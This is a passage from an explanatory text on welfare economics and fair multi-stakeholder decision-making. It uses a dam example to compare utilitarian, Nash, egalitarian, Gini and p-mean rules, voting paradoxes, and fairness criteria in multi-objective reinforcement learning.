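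He accepted that governments treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and he firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption are unstable. He objected only to presenting equal capacity as a scientific finding. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of his later comment on the dispute, describes its practical implications as "very slender".

That seems right for the dam. The operator has to release some amount of water, and without comparing the groups, the only test left is Pareto efficiency, which all four policies pass. Sen describes how, from the 1940s, many welfare economists gave up such comparisons and kept only the Pareto criterion.

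John Harsanyi defended the comparisons themselves. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he starts with a spare concert ticket. Anyone deciding which friend should have it will ask who would enjoy the concert most, and that is a comparison of utility between people. Harsanyi explains what makes it meaningful with an extended utility function:

$$U_i(A_i)=V(A_i,R_i)$$

*A* stands for a person's circumstances and *R* for the psychological traits, shaped by genes, education and experience, that shape the person's tastes. *V* represents the psychological laws that connect these traits and circumstances to satisfaction. The laws are the same for everybody, and people have different utility functions because their traits differ. Comparing two people means estimating *V* for each of them, and these estimates can be meaningful even if they are wrong.

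Harsanyi admits that little is known about *V* and that errors are most likely when the other person has a very different cultural or social background. This is a serious limitation for decisions about a lake, where engineers may well understand hotel owners better than subsistence fishers. By his argument, though, evaluators can reduce these errors by learning more about the people concerned.

Each group's scores need a justification before anyone adds them to another group's. The table puts B's step from P4 to P2 at 3 points and its step from P2 to P1 at 2. Harsanyi uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern that can test whether the first step matters more to B. If it does, B should prefer P2 for certain to a coin toss between P1 and P4. Enough questions like this determine the relative sizes of all of B's steps. Critics, including John Rawls,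 object that the answers show only how people feel about gambling. Even if the critics are wrong, the method doesn't set the unit or zero point of B's scale, so it can't show how B's points compare with C's.

### How much comparison a rule needs

Rules for choosing a policy differ in which comparisons between stakeholders they require. Harsanyi distinguishes comparing differences ("C gains more from this change than A loses") from comparing levels ("C is worse off than A"). Maximising the total requires only differences, because adding 10 to all of C's scores raises every total equally and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Maximising the lowest score requires only levels, so it is unaffected by taking the square root of every score, which changes the differences but keeps the order. In the dam table, doing this leaves P3 with the highest minimum but moves the largest total from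 P1 to P2.

The least demanding kind of information is each person's ranking of the options, but rankings alone aren't enough. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that uses only these rankings, always produces a consistent group ranking and satisfies a few mild conditions must let one person dictate the result. Sen explains that adding the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help without comparisons between people. Comparing people's levels of satisfaction is enough to escape Arrow's result, even without comparing the sizes of their gains and losses. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats conditions like Arrow's as limits on what information a judgement may use, so choosing a rule also means choosing which facts about people to ignore.

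Comparisons can be rough and still be useful. Sen's example is the burning of Rome: one can be confident that Nero gained less from it than all the other Romans lost, without being able to put everyone's utility on an exact scale. The dam works similarly. If one of C's points is worth *m* of A's or B's, the totals are:

- P1: 17 + *m*
- P2: 12 + 4*m*
- P3: 10 + 5*m*
- P4: 13 + 2*m*

P1 has the largest total if *m* is below about 1.67, P2 if it is between 1.67 and 2, and P3 if it is above 2. P4 never has the largest total. People who can't agree on an exact rate may still agree that it is well above 2, which is enough to choose P3 by this rule. If their estimates range from 1 to 3, P1, P2 and P3 are all still possible, and they need to discuss the rate further.

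*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out a similar gap in Harsanyi's best-known theorem. The theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about rational choice, and the comparisons between people enter through the weights.

A recent theory makes the search for a common unit more precise. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable when the same added good raises each of them by the same amount:

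$$u_i(\varphi_t(x))=u_i(x)+t \quad\text{for every person } i$$

Here *x* is a situation and φ adds *t* units of the good to it. The good may be a physical commodity or a more abstract change, but its definition can't depend on anyone's preferences. Caradonna and Raines show that some well-known ways of combining utilities, including adding them up after scaling everyone's to the same range, differ only in the unit they use. Different units generally lead to different group rankings, so choosing one still requires an economic or ethical reason. Money is an obvious candidate, but a scale in euros counts a euro equally for a fisher and a hotel owner, even though it may matter far more to the fisher. The theory is useful because it makes this assumption explicit, though Caradonna and Raines don't claim to have measured what anyone feels.

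Sen questions whether we should compare feelings. He would rather compare what people are able to do and be, which includes things an observer can check, such as whether they have enough to eat. For the village and the sailing club, an evaluator could count days without drinking water. This largely avoids the problem of adaptation, since the count stays the same even if the villagers get used to thirst. Someone still has to make a value judgement about which conditions matter and how much.

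### Regret and thresholds in water planning

Water planners have to apply these measures without knowing future rainfall or demand. They simulate each plan in many possible futures and summarise the results in a robustness score. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, break the calculation into three steps. The planner first decides whether to keep the raw performance, convert it to regret or mark it as pass or fail, then chooses which futures to count, and finally combines the results into one number. For performance *f* in futures *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, two common scores are:

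$$\text{Largest regret}=\max_j\Big[\max_{\pi'} f(\pi',s_j)-f(\pi,s_j)\Big]$$

$$\text{Share of futures passed}=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j: f(\pi,s_j)\ge\tau\,\}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". Planners call the second kind of score *satisficing*, because they use it to find plans that are good enough instead of the best. McPhail and colleagues recommend thresholds for hard requirements, such as a city not running out of water. They suggest regret when planners worry about building expensive capacity that nobody will need, and raw performance when the aim is to do as much good as possible with a fixed budget. They also cite an earlier comparison in which switching between two regret scores and two satisficing scores could significantly change the chosen plan.

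A proposed canal in southern India would carry water 299 kilometres from the Godavari basin to the drier Krishna basin. It would help farms and the city of Hyderabad but threaten the river below the intake, where tribal communities fish. Researchers simulated 79 optimised plans, the rule proposed by the regional authorities, and no transfer. Under historical conditions, the optimised plans left 2.4–3.8% of water demand unmet, compared with 17% with no transfer.

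They then tested the options under changes in climate and demand. With all basins and sectors counted together, the no-transfer option ranked first on both average and worst-case performance. The optimised plan that moves the least water, which is still about 5 billion cubic metres a year, ranked first on largest regret. Whether the canal should carry any water therefore depended on the measure, probably because regret penalises the no-transfer option for shortages that other plans would have avoided.

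The ranking of the options also depended on whose interests were counted. The researchers ranked the options in 720 ways, varying the interests, the attitude to risk and the sample of futures. Transferring no water came in the top two in at least half of these rankings and in the bottom two in about a quarter. It suited the Godavari basin's water users and river, while the authorities' rule suited the Krishna basin's water users.

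Before combining the objectives, the researchers rescaled each one to a range of 0 to 1, so the results also depend on how large a water shortage in the river counts as equal to a given shortage in the fields. Separate thresholds would avoid the rescaling, since each group could state its minimum in its own units. But planners would then have to decide which minimums are reasonable, because a group that asks for a higher one gets more protection.

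## Rules for combining stakeholders' scores

Even if the three groups around the dam agree on a common scale, so that a score of 5 means the same to each of them, they still need a welfare function to combine their scores. The most common functions differ in which of the four policies they rank highest.

### Four rules and three winners

In the table, $s_{(1)}$ is the lowest of a policy's three scores, $s_{(2)}$ the middle one and $s_{(3)}$ the highest. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

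| Rule | Formula | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $s_A+s_B+s_C$ | **18** | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | $s_A\times s_B\times s_C$ | 72 | **144** | 125 | 60 |
| Minimum | $s_{(1)}$ | 1 | 4 | **5** | 2 |
| Generalised Gini | $0.6\,s_{(1)}+0.3\,s_{(2)}+0.1\,s_{(3)}$ | 3.9 | 4.8 | **5.0** | 3.1 |

The utilitarian rule adds up the stakeholders' scores, counting a point the same whoever gets it. It ranks P1 above P2 because P1 gives A and B a combined five more points and C three fewer.

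The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and it responds to proportional changes in scores. Moving from P1 to P2 cuts A's score by a third and B's by a quarter but quadruples C's, so the product doubles. Moving from P2 to P3 cuts A's and B's scores by a sixth each and raises C's by only a quarter, so the product falls.

The minimum, or egalitarian, rule depends only on the worst-off group's score, so P3 would beat P2 even if P2 gave A and B 10 points each.

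The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the scores before weighting them, so the largest weight goes to whichever group is worst off. With equal weights, the function gives the average score, and with all the weight on the lowest score, it gives the minimum. For the dam, P3 wins whenever the lowest score has more than half of the weight. With weights of 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22, P2 wins, and with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, P1 does. The rule therefore leaves most of the disagreement unresolved until someone sets the weights.

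The name comes from the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists a welfare function that takes the average score and subtracts the average times the Gini coefficient. For three groups, this is equivalent to weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and P3 again ranks first.

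### Requirements that separate the rules

One way to choose a rule is to decide what any acceptable rule must do. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask for three properties:

- *Efficiency*: a policy that Pareto-dominates another must get a higher value.
- *Impartiality*: swapping scores between groups must not change the value, so 9, 8 and 1 count the same as 1, 9 and 8.
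- *The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*: moving points from a better-off group to a worse-off one must raise the value, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

Under P4, for example, moving one point from A to C changes the scores from 10, 3 and 2 to 9, 3 and 3. The product rises from 60 to 81, the minimum from 2 to 3, and the generalised Gini value from 3.1 to 3.6, while the sum stays at 15. A plain sum is efficient and impartial, but *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it generally fails to ensure equity.

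A fourth requirement, independence of scale, has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, which all four rules satisfy, requires the ranking of policies to stay the same when every group multiplies its scores by the same positive number. The strong form requires this even when each group chooses its own positive number.

| Rule | Efficiency | Impartiality | Transfer principle | Separate changes of unit |
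|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Product, all scores positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | Only when every group gains | Yes | Partly | No |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The minimum is only partly efficient, because it is the same for P3 as for a policy that scores 9, 9 and 5. It only partly satisfies the transfer principle, because a transfer from A to B under P1 would leave C's score, and therefore the minimum, at 1.

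Minimising a measure of inequality alone can select a decision that is worse for everyone. In an example from *Welfarist Control Design*, one decision gives two people losses of 1 and 2, and another gives them losses of 3 each. The Gini coefficient is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so minimising it selects the second, which is worse for both people. The equity index from Lake Como has the same weakness, which is one reason to use such an index only alongside other objectives.

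Counting the groups that reach a threshold violates the transfer principle. With a threshold of 5, two groups pass when the scores are 5, 5 and 2. If the first group gives the third a point, only one passes. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* excludes such counts from the welfare functions it covers because their value changes in steps.

### The product needs a zero point

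Tripling C's scores, as in the earlier example, changes the winner under the sum, the minimum and the generalised Gini function (which then picks P2). P2 still wins under the product, because every product triples. The product is therefore attractive when nobody can say how one group's points compare with another's.

However, the product rule depends on the zero point of each stakeholder's scale. If C adds 10 to all its scores, the products become 792, 504, 375 and 360, and P1 wins.

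*Welfarist Control Design* explains where the zero should come from. When no comparison between people is possible, a few standard conditions leave only rules that follow one person's scores. One way out is to let the ranking depend on a fixed benchmark outcome as well. This leads to multiplying each group's gain over the benchmark $s^0$:

$$W(\pi)=\prod_i \big(s_i(\pi)-s_i^0\big)$$

The benchmark must be worse for every group than any policy under consideration, and current practice often isn't. If P4 is the benchmark, A and C each lose a point under P1, but the two losses multiply to a positive number, and P1 gets the highest product of the four policies. Engineers can often use a complete failure of the service as the benchmark instead.

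The benchmark also affects who gets more. Suppose A has private wells and would score 4.8 without the dam, while B and C would score 0. The products are then 33.6 for P1, 28.8 for P2, 5 for P3 and 31.2 for P4, so P1 wins and C scores 1. Rewarding a group for needing an agreement less makes sense as a prediction of how people bargain, but it is much harder to defend as a standard of fairness.

The paper applies the rules to an electricity grid that can't take all the solar power its customers produce. If a lost kilowatt-hour matters equally to everyone, the sum applies, and the operator minimises the total power lost. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, the minimum applies, and the operator minimises the largest cut. If customers' losses aren't comparable, the operator can use the product, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark, and nobody then loses all their output. The operator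 should publish its assumption about customers' losses along with the rule, so customers can challenge it.

### One family from the minimum to the sum

The generalised p-mean contains three of the four rules as special cases. For *N* stakeholders with positive scores,

$$M_p(s)=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1, the power mean of the *N* stakeholders' scores is their average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. It approaches the *N*th root of the scores' product as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Lower values of *p* give low scores more influence on the result.

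| *p* | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **6.00** | 5.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 (Nash) | 4.16 | **5.24** | 5.00 | 3.91 |
| −1 | 2.43 | **5.14** | 5.00 | 3.21 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1.00 | 4.00 | **5.00** | 2.00 |

P1 is best when *p* is above about 0.56, P3 is best when it is below about −2.4, and P2 is best in between. P4 is never best. People who disagree about fairness can use these ranges to see whether their disagreement affects which policy they choose. For example, someone who favours *p* = 0 and someone who favours *p* = −2 would both choose P2.

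Some papers use *α-fairness* instead, which gives the same rankings when α = 1 − *p*. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), which replicates a method for learning fair policies from existing data, describes α-fairness as the sum at α = 0, Nash welfare at α = 1, and the minimum as α approaches infinity.

The family works badly near zero. For any *p* of 0 or below, a single score of zero makes the whole value zero, so a policy that scores 10, 10 and 0 ties with one that scores 1, 1 and 0. *Exploring Distributive Justice In Many-Objective Optimization*, Znabei's master's thesis on dams in the Eastern Nile basin, reports anomalies near zero with a closely related function. Znabei added a utilitarian, an egalitarian or a prioritarian objective (one that gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off) to six existing ones. Adding the egalitarian objective widened the range of policies and revealed possible compromises,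 but adding the prioritarian one unexpectedly produced policies that scored lower on average on that objective. Evaluators should therefore check the finished policies against their chosen rule, even if they included it in the search.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The sum allows large losses for one group, so it needs a defence. The best-known one is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain with very little mathematics. It has three premises:

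1. Each person judges risky prospects by their expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
2. The overall moral judgement of prospects also follows expected utility.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is *ex-ante Pareto*, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

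Suppose that A and B can each get either a good season or the worst possible one. A fair coin decides which, in one of two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Good season for both | Worst season for both |
| Lottery 2 | Good for A, worst for B | Worst for A, good for B |

Each group has an even chance of a good season in both lotteries, so neither group has a reason to prefer one to the other. By ex-ante Pareto, the two lotteries are equally good overall. Let *W* be the overall value, with *W* = 0 when both groups have their worst season. By the second premise, the two lotteries must have the same expected value:

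$$\tfrac12 W(\text{both good})+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12 W(\text{only A good})+\tfrac12 W(\text{only B good})$$

The value of a good season for both is therefore the value of a good season for A alone plus the value of one for B alone. When only A's situation varies, the overall judgement has to follow A's own, so A's part must be A's utility times some positive weight. The same goes for B, which gives:

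$$W=w_A\,u_A+w_B\,u_B$$

The result is striking because none of the premises involves addition. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so C's points could count three times as much as A's. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. All utilities then belong on the same scale, with equal weights.

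### The egalitarian reply

An egalitarian can object that the two lotteries aren't equally good. Lottery 1 always leaves A and B equally well off, while Lottery 2 always leaves one of them with the worst season and the other with a good one. Because they care about that inequality, they can accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles, and the proof then fails.

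A group's utility function can move far from a weighted sum only if its judgements substantially violate the Pareto conditions. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the violation is small, the function differs from a weighted sum by at most half of the permitted violation.

Egalitarians also have to decide how much total benefit to give up for equality. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, compares three outcomes:

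| Outcome | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 199 | 200 |
| 3 | 101 | 200 |

Someone who cares only about equality ranks outcome 1 first, and a utilitarian ranks it last. Most people who value both equality and the total would rank outcome 2 first, outcome 1 second and outcome 3 last. Compared with outcome 1, outcome 2 has slightly less equality and a much higher total, while outcome 3 has much less equality and only a slightly higher total. Parfit admits that people who hold both values have no principled way to weigh them against each other. Whoever sets the weights in a generalised Gini function has the same difficulty.

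Valuing equality for its own sake also has an odd consequence. Lowering A's and B's scores under P1 to C's score of 1 would make the groups equal without helping anyone, yet someone who holds this view must call the change an improvement in at least one respect.

### The prioritarian reply

A prioritarian avoids this consequence by giving more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is, and no weight to the gaps between people. On this view, reducing A and B to 1 is in no way an improvement.

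Prioritarians can accept Harsanyi's theorem because, as Sen objected, the utilities in it come from choices between gambles and needn't measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for instance, two people with a well-being of 5 each have a larger total utility than one with 10 and one with 0, although total well-being is the same. Treating the dam scores as well-being and adding their square roots gives 6.83 for P1, 6.90 for P2, 6.71 for P3 and 6.31 for P4, so P2 ranks first.

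According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem still links two attitudes that people usually consider separately, because the curve that gives priority to the worse-off also describes how much risk is good for each person. With a square-root curve, keeping one's present well-being is better than an even gamble between doubling it and losing all of it. With a straight line, the two are equally good, and the theorem supports adding up well-being itself. Following the philosopher John Broome, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find the straight line implausible at first sight. In *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen's objection. One of her suggestions is that well-being has no single natural unit, and that choices under risk are a reasonable way to supply one.

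The difference between equality and priority affects which formula to use. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, note that p-means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a certain list of standard conditions. One condition usually on that list is that people whom a decision doesn't affect shouldn't influence it. The generalised Gini function violates it. Suppose A and B can have either 4 and 5 or 2 and 10, and C's score is the same either way. With the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

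| C's score | A = 4, B = 5 | A = 2, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.7** | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 | **5.2** |

The better choice for A and B depends on C's score, even though the choice doesn't change that score. A prioritarian should find this hard to accept, because A's and B's scores are the same in both rows. A p-mean would suit a prioritarian better. An egalitarian may welcome the dependence, because C's score changes how far A is behind the others.

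### Lorenz dominance

People who can't agree on weights may still agree that some policies are worse under any reasonable ones. To find such policies, we sort each policy's scores from lowest to highest and add them up step by step:

| Policy | Worst-off group | Worst-off two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| P2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| P3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| P4 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

One policy *Lorenz-dominates* another if its total is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. P2 beats P4 in all three columns, and P3 beats P4 in two and ties in the third, so both rule out P4. P4 is Pareto-efficient only because no other policy gives A as much.

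These running totals determine the generalised Gini value. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the value equals 0.3 times the first column plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. Each multiplier is the drop from one weight to the next, with the last weight dropping to zero. A policy that Lorenz-dominates another therefore has the higher value for every set of positive, strictly decreasing weights.

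P1 survives because no other policy matches its total in the last column. A policy that scored 10, 9 and 0 could survive for the same reason. Lorenz dominance never excludes the policy with the largest sum, however badly the worst-off group does, unless another policy has the same sum. Some learning algorithms use Lorenz dominance to decide which policies to keep, which shortens the list sensibly but doesn't protect C.

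### Rules that use only rankings

If the groups don't trust scores at all, they can vote. The table shows each group's ranking of the policies and the points each policy gets under the *Borda count*. With four policies, a group's first choice gets 3 points, its second 2, its third 1 and its last 0.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P4 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| B | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
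| C | P3 | P2 | P4 | P1 |
| **Borda points per group** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest method is a majority vote on each pair of policies. Groups A and B prefer P1 to P2, B and C prefer P2 to P4, and A and C prefer P4 to P1. Each of these policies loses to another by two groups to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Whoever sets the order of voting can use this to make any of the four policies win. For example, if P1 first faces P2, the winner faces P4, and that winner faces P3, then P3 wins, although A and B both prefer P1 and P2 to P3.

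The Borda count avoids the cycle. P1 and P2 get 5 points each, and P3 and P4 get 4. But removing P4 from the list breaks the tie. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the remaining policies, P1 gets 4, P2 gets 3 and P3 gets 2. P1 now beats P2, although no group has changed its mind about either of them. (The reward models used in RLHF can behave much like a Borda count when they pool people's comparisons.)

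By Arrow's theorem, such trouble is unavoidable for rules of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* spells out the conditions behind it:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
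- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's strict preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem concerns four conditions on a rule for combining stakeholders' rankings: the rule works for any set of rankings, it follows any preference that all stakeholders share, no single stakeholder always decides the result, and the order of two options depends only on how stakeholders rank those two (independence). With three or more options, no rule can meet all four and always put the options in a consistent order. Pairwise majority voting meets the four conditions but can produce a cycle. The Borda count always produces an order but violates independence.

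The theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't show that every vote goes wrong. If the groups are voting only on the lake's level, and each group likes levels less the further they are from its favourite, cycles can't occur, and the middle group's favourite beats every other level in a majority vote. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that compare scores between groups, such as the sum and the minimum. For the dam, the choice is therefore between justifying a common scale, justifying a benchmark for the product, and accepting a voting rule that is open to some manipulation.

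### A short list of policies for every p

If nobody can agree on a rule, engineers can instead prepare a few policies that between them do well under many rules. Kim and colleagues do this for all p-means from the minimum to the average. Their *portfolio* is a small set of policies with a guarantee: for every *p*, at least one policy in the set reaches a share α of the best achievable value. (This α is separate from the one in α-fairness.)

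The algorithm relies on the fact that a policy's p-mean never falls as *p* rises. If a policy's value at one *p* is already 90% of the best achievable value at some higher *p*, the policy is good enough everywhere in between. The steps are:

1. Start at $p_0=-\ln N/\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about −10.4 for three stakeholders and α = 0.9. At this *p* and below, the p-mean is at most 1/α times the lowest score, so the best policy for $p_0$ is good enough for every lower *p*.
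2. Search upwards, repeatedly halving the interval, for a higher *p* up to which this policy is certain to be good enough.
3. Find the best policy for that new *p*, add it to the set, and continue until *p* reaches 1.

The number of policies is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. Each new step except possibly the last requires the best achievable value to rise by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and it can't rise by more than a factor of κ in total. The number of stakeholders doesn't appear in the bound, so a portfolio for a thousand groups needn't be longer than one for three. But the guarantee requires every reward to be strictly positive, because κ has no finite value if a reward can be zero.

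Kim and colleagues tested the method on a made-up disaster in which 12 clusters of neighbourhoods need aid. The clusters differ in income, population density and distance from critical infrastructure. The 10,000 candidate policies had priorities such as the poorest clusters first or the greatest need first. A second test used data on 2,100 women in an Indian health-call programme and 200 candidate policies. For each portfolio, the table shows the share of the best candidate's value that it reached at its least favourable *p*, next to the average for the same number of randomly chosen policies.

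| Policies | Disaster relief | Random policies | Health calls | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.534 | 0.924 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.982 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.609 | 0.982 | 0.625 |

Four policies were thus almost as good as 10,000 for anyone who accepts some p-mean. Random policies are easy to beat, though. A fairer baseline, which takes the best policy for each of four randomly chosen values of *p*, reached 0.888 in disaster relief. A variant of the algorithm that needs less computation found a single disaster-relief policy that reached 0.885, so one policy can do much better than 0.706.

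The variant tries the two ends of the range first, then the part that looks worst covered. It needed only 4 optimisations to find four policies, compared with 43 for the main algorithm, but those four reached only 0.921. Using fewer optimisations matters a great deal when each one means training a new policy, but hardly at all when the computer is searching a list of finished policies.

The guarantee also assumes that the computer finds the best policy for each *p*. In a third test, a simulated taxi divided its time between four routes. A portfolio of eight policies, built for a target of 0.9, reached only 0.87, although an earlier one with three policies had reached 0.97. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the learning and the difficulty of finding optimal policies.

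All p-means treat stakeholders alike, so these portfolios don't help people who disagree about whose interests deserve more weight. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build portfolios of language models that cover every possible weighting of a list of rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Specifying a weighting of ten rewards takes nine numbers, rather than the single *p* that specifies a p-mean. The guaranteed maximum portfolio size is much larger than for p-means, because it grows exponentially with the number of rewards.

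A portfolio also leaves the final choice open, and it can exclude the option that people would have settled on. For the dam, P1 and P3 are the only pair of policies that reaches 90% of the best value for every *p*. The pair never falls below 94%, because P3 is nearly as good as P2 wherever P2 is best. A council that receives this short list still has to decide whether C gets a score of 1 or 5. The list omits P2, which gives C a 4 and lowers A's and B's scores less than P3 does.

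## Fairness on average and fairness in every run

In the earlier tables, each group had one fixed score for each dam policy. In practice, results vary from year to year because rainfall varies and some policies choose at random. A run is one complete trial of a policy, such as a year at the dam. An evaluator can average each group's results over many runs and then apply the welfare function, or apply the welfare function to each run and then average. Both orders give the same answer when the welfare function is a plain sum, but they can favour different policies when it is non-linear, such as the product or the minimum.

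### Averaging before or after

Let **R** be the return vector from one run of policy π, *W* the welfare function and 𝔼 the average over runs. The two criteria are:

$$\text{SER}(\pi)=W\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{R}]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{ESR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[W(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

SER stands for *scalarised expected returns* and ESR for *expected scalarised returns*. Scalarising a vector means turning it into one number. The table applies both criteria to four policies for two groups, using the product as the welfare function.

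| Policy | One run (A, B) | Average (A, B) | SER: product of averages | ESR: average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour A | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 10, 0 or 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Steady | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 25 | 25 |

The coin beats the steady policy 25 to 16 under SER but loses 16 to 0 under ESR. Taking turns within each run does best under both, but it isn't always possible. For example, a single donor kidney can't go to two patients.

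Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose ESR because a policy can look fair on average even when every run is unfair. The better criterion depends on the situation. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes many videos every day and cares about average speed and power use, which suits SER. ESR is better for a patient who will have a treatment only once and cares about that one outcome.

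The length of a run matters too. Suppose the dam operator flips the coin every year, and the evaluator multiplies the two groups' average scores over *n* years. The average product is then 25(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0 for one year, 12.5 for two and 16.7 for three, so the coin scores higher than the steady policy once a run lasts three years. Farmers with savings might accept a three-year average, but a farmer who would lose the farm after one failed harvest could not.

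ESR is also sensitive to the exact form of the welfare function. The product of the two groups' scores, its square root and its logarithm all rank fixed pairs of positive scores in the same order, but their averages can rank policies differently when scores vary. Suppose one policy always gives both groups 4, while another gives both 7 in good years and 1 in equally common bad years. The average product is higher for the variable policy (25 to 16), the average square root is 4 for both, and the average logarithm is higher for the steady policy (2.8 to 1.9). The choice of formula therefore also affects how much risk the groups bear.

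### Equal chances or equal outcomes

Economists had a version of this argument in the 1960s. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to Harsanyi's 1955 argument for adding up utilities. Suppose an indivisible good can go to A or B, and both outcomes are equally good overall. Harsanyi's premises imply that flipping a coin is no better than giving the good to A. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives B a fair chance.

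ESR is open to the same objection. Under ESR, the value of a mixture of policies is the average of their separate values, so the coin and always favouring A both score 0. Under SER, the coin scores 25, so equal chances do raise the score. But taking turns also scores 25, even though the coin leaves one group with nothing in every run. Someone who wants equal outcomes, like the egalitarian who rejected Harsanyi's proof, will find that unacceptable.

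Each criterion has a drawback. If both groups judge a gamble by their average score, both prefer the coin (an average of 5) to the steady policy (4). ESR still selects the steady policy, which violates ex-ante Pareto. Under SER, the best choice changes after the toss. Once the coin has landed for A, the rest of the plan gives A 10 and B 0, a product of 0, so flipping again scores higher. A chance of winning is a reasonable substitute for an equal result when the loser can easily recover, as a sailing club can from one poor season, but not when the loser goes without drinking water.

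*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) allows a compromise between ESR and SER. It applies one function to the results of each run, averages the outputs across runs, and then applies a second function to the averages. Adjusting the two functions moves the criterion gradually from one to the other.

### Why the policy may need a memory

Many learning methods estimate, for each state and action, the total reward still to come. They can ignore past rewards because rewards add up, so the action with the most reward to come gives the highest final total whatever the total so far. With a non-linear welfare function, the best action can also depend on past rewards.

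Siddique and colleagues give an example with a generalised Gini function that puts a weight of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher. So far, group A has received 10 points and group B none. The last action can either give B 10 points or give each group 5. If only future rewards count, the first action has a value of 2 and the second 5. If past rewards also count, the first action leaves both groups with 10 points, for a value of 10. The second leaves A with 15 and B with 5, for a value of 7. A policy with no memory of A's earlier 10 points would wrongly pick the second action.

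The loss can grow with the number of people. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of *n* users, chosen at random, first gets a point. The policy then gives a point to everyone except one user of its choice. A policy that records who got the first point can leave that user out, so everyone ends with one point and the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product) is 1. A memoryless policy picks the right user with probability 1/*n*, and any other choice leaves someone with 0 points, which makes the geometric mean 0. Its ESR value is therefore 1/*n*. Under SER, a memoryless policy that chooses at random still scores the maximum of 1, because every user averages one point.

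Even a policy that maximizes a weighted sum can need memory if stakeholders discount the future at different rates. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and each year's delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for one and by 0.5 for the other. After three years, the weights on their rewards are 0.73 and 0.13. A policy that resets the weights to equal will depart from its earlier plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that, in general, consistent weights must depend on history.

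### Welfare Q-learning step by step

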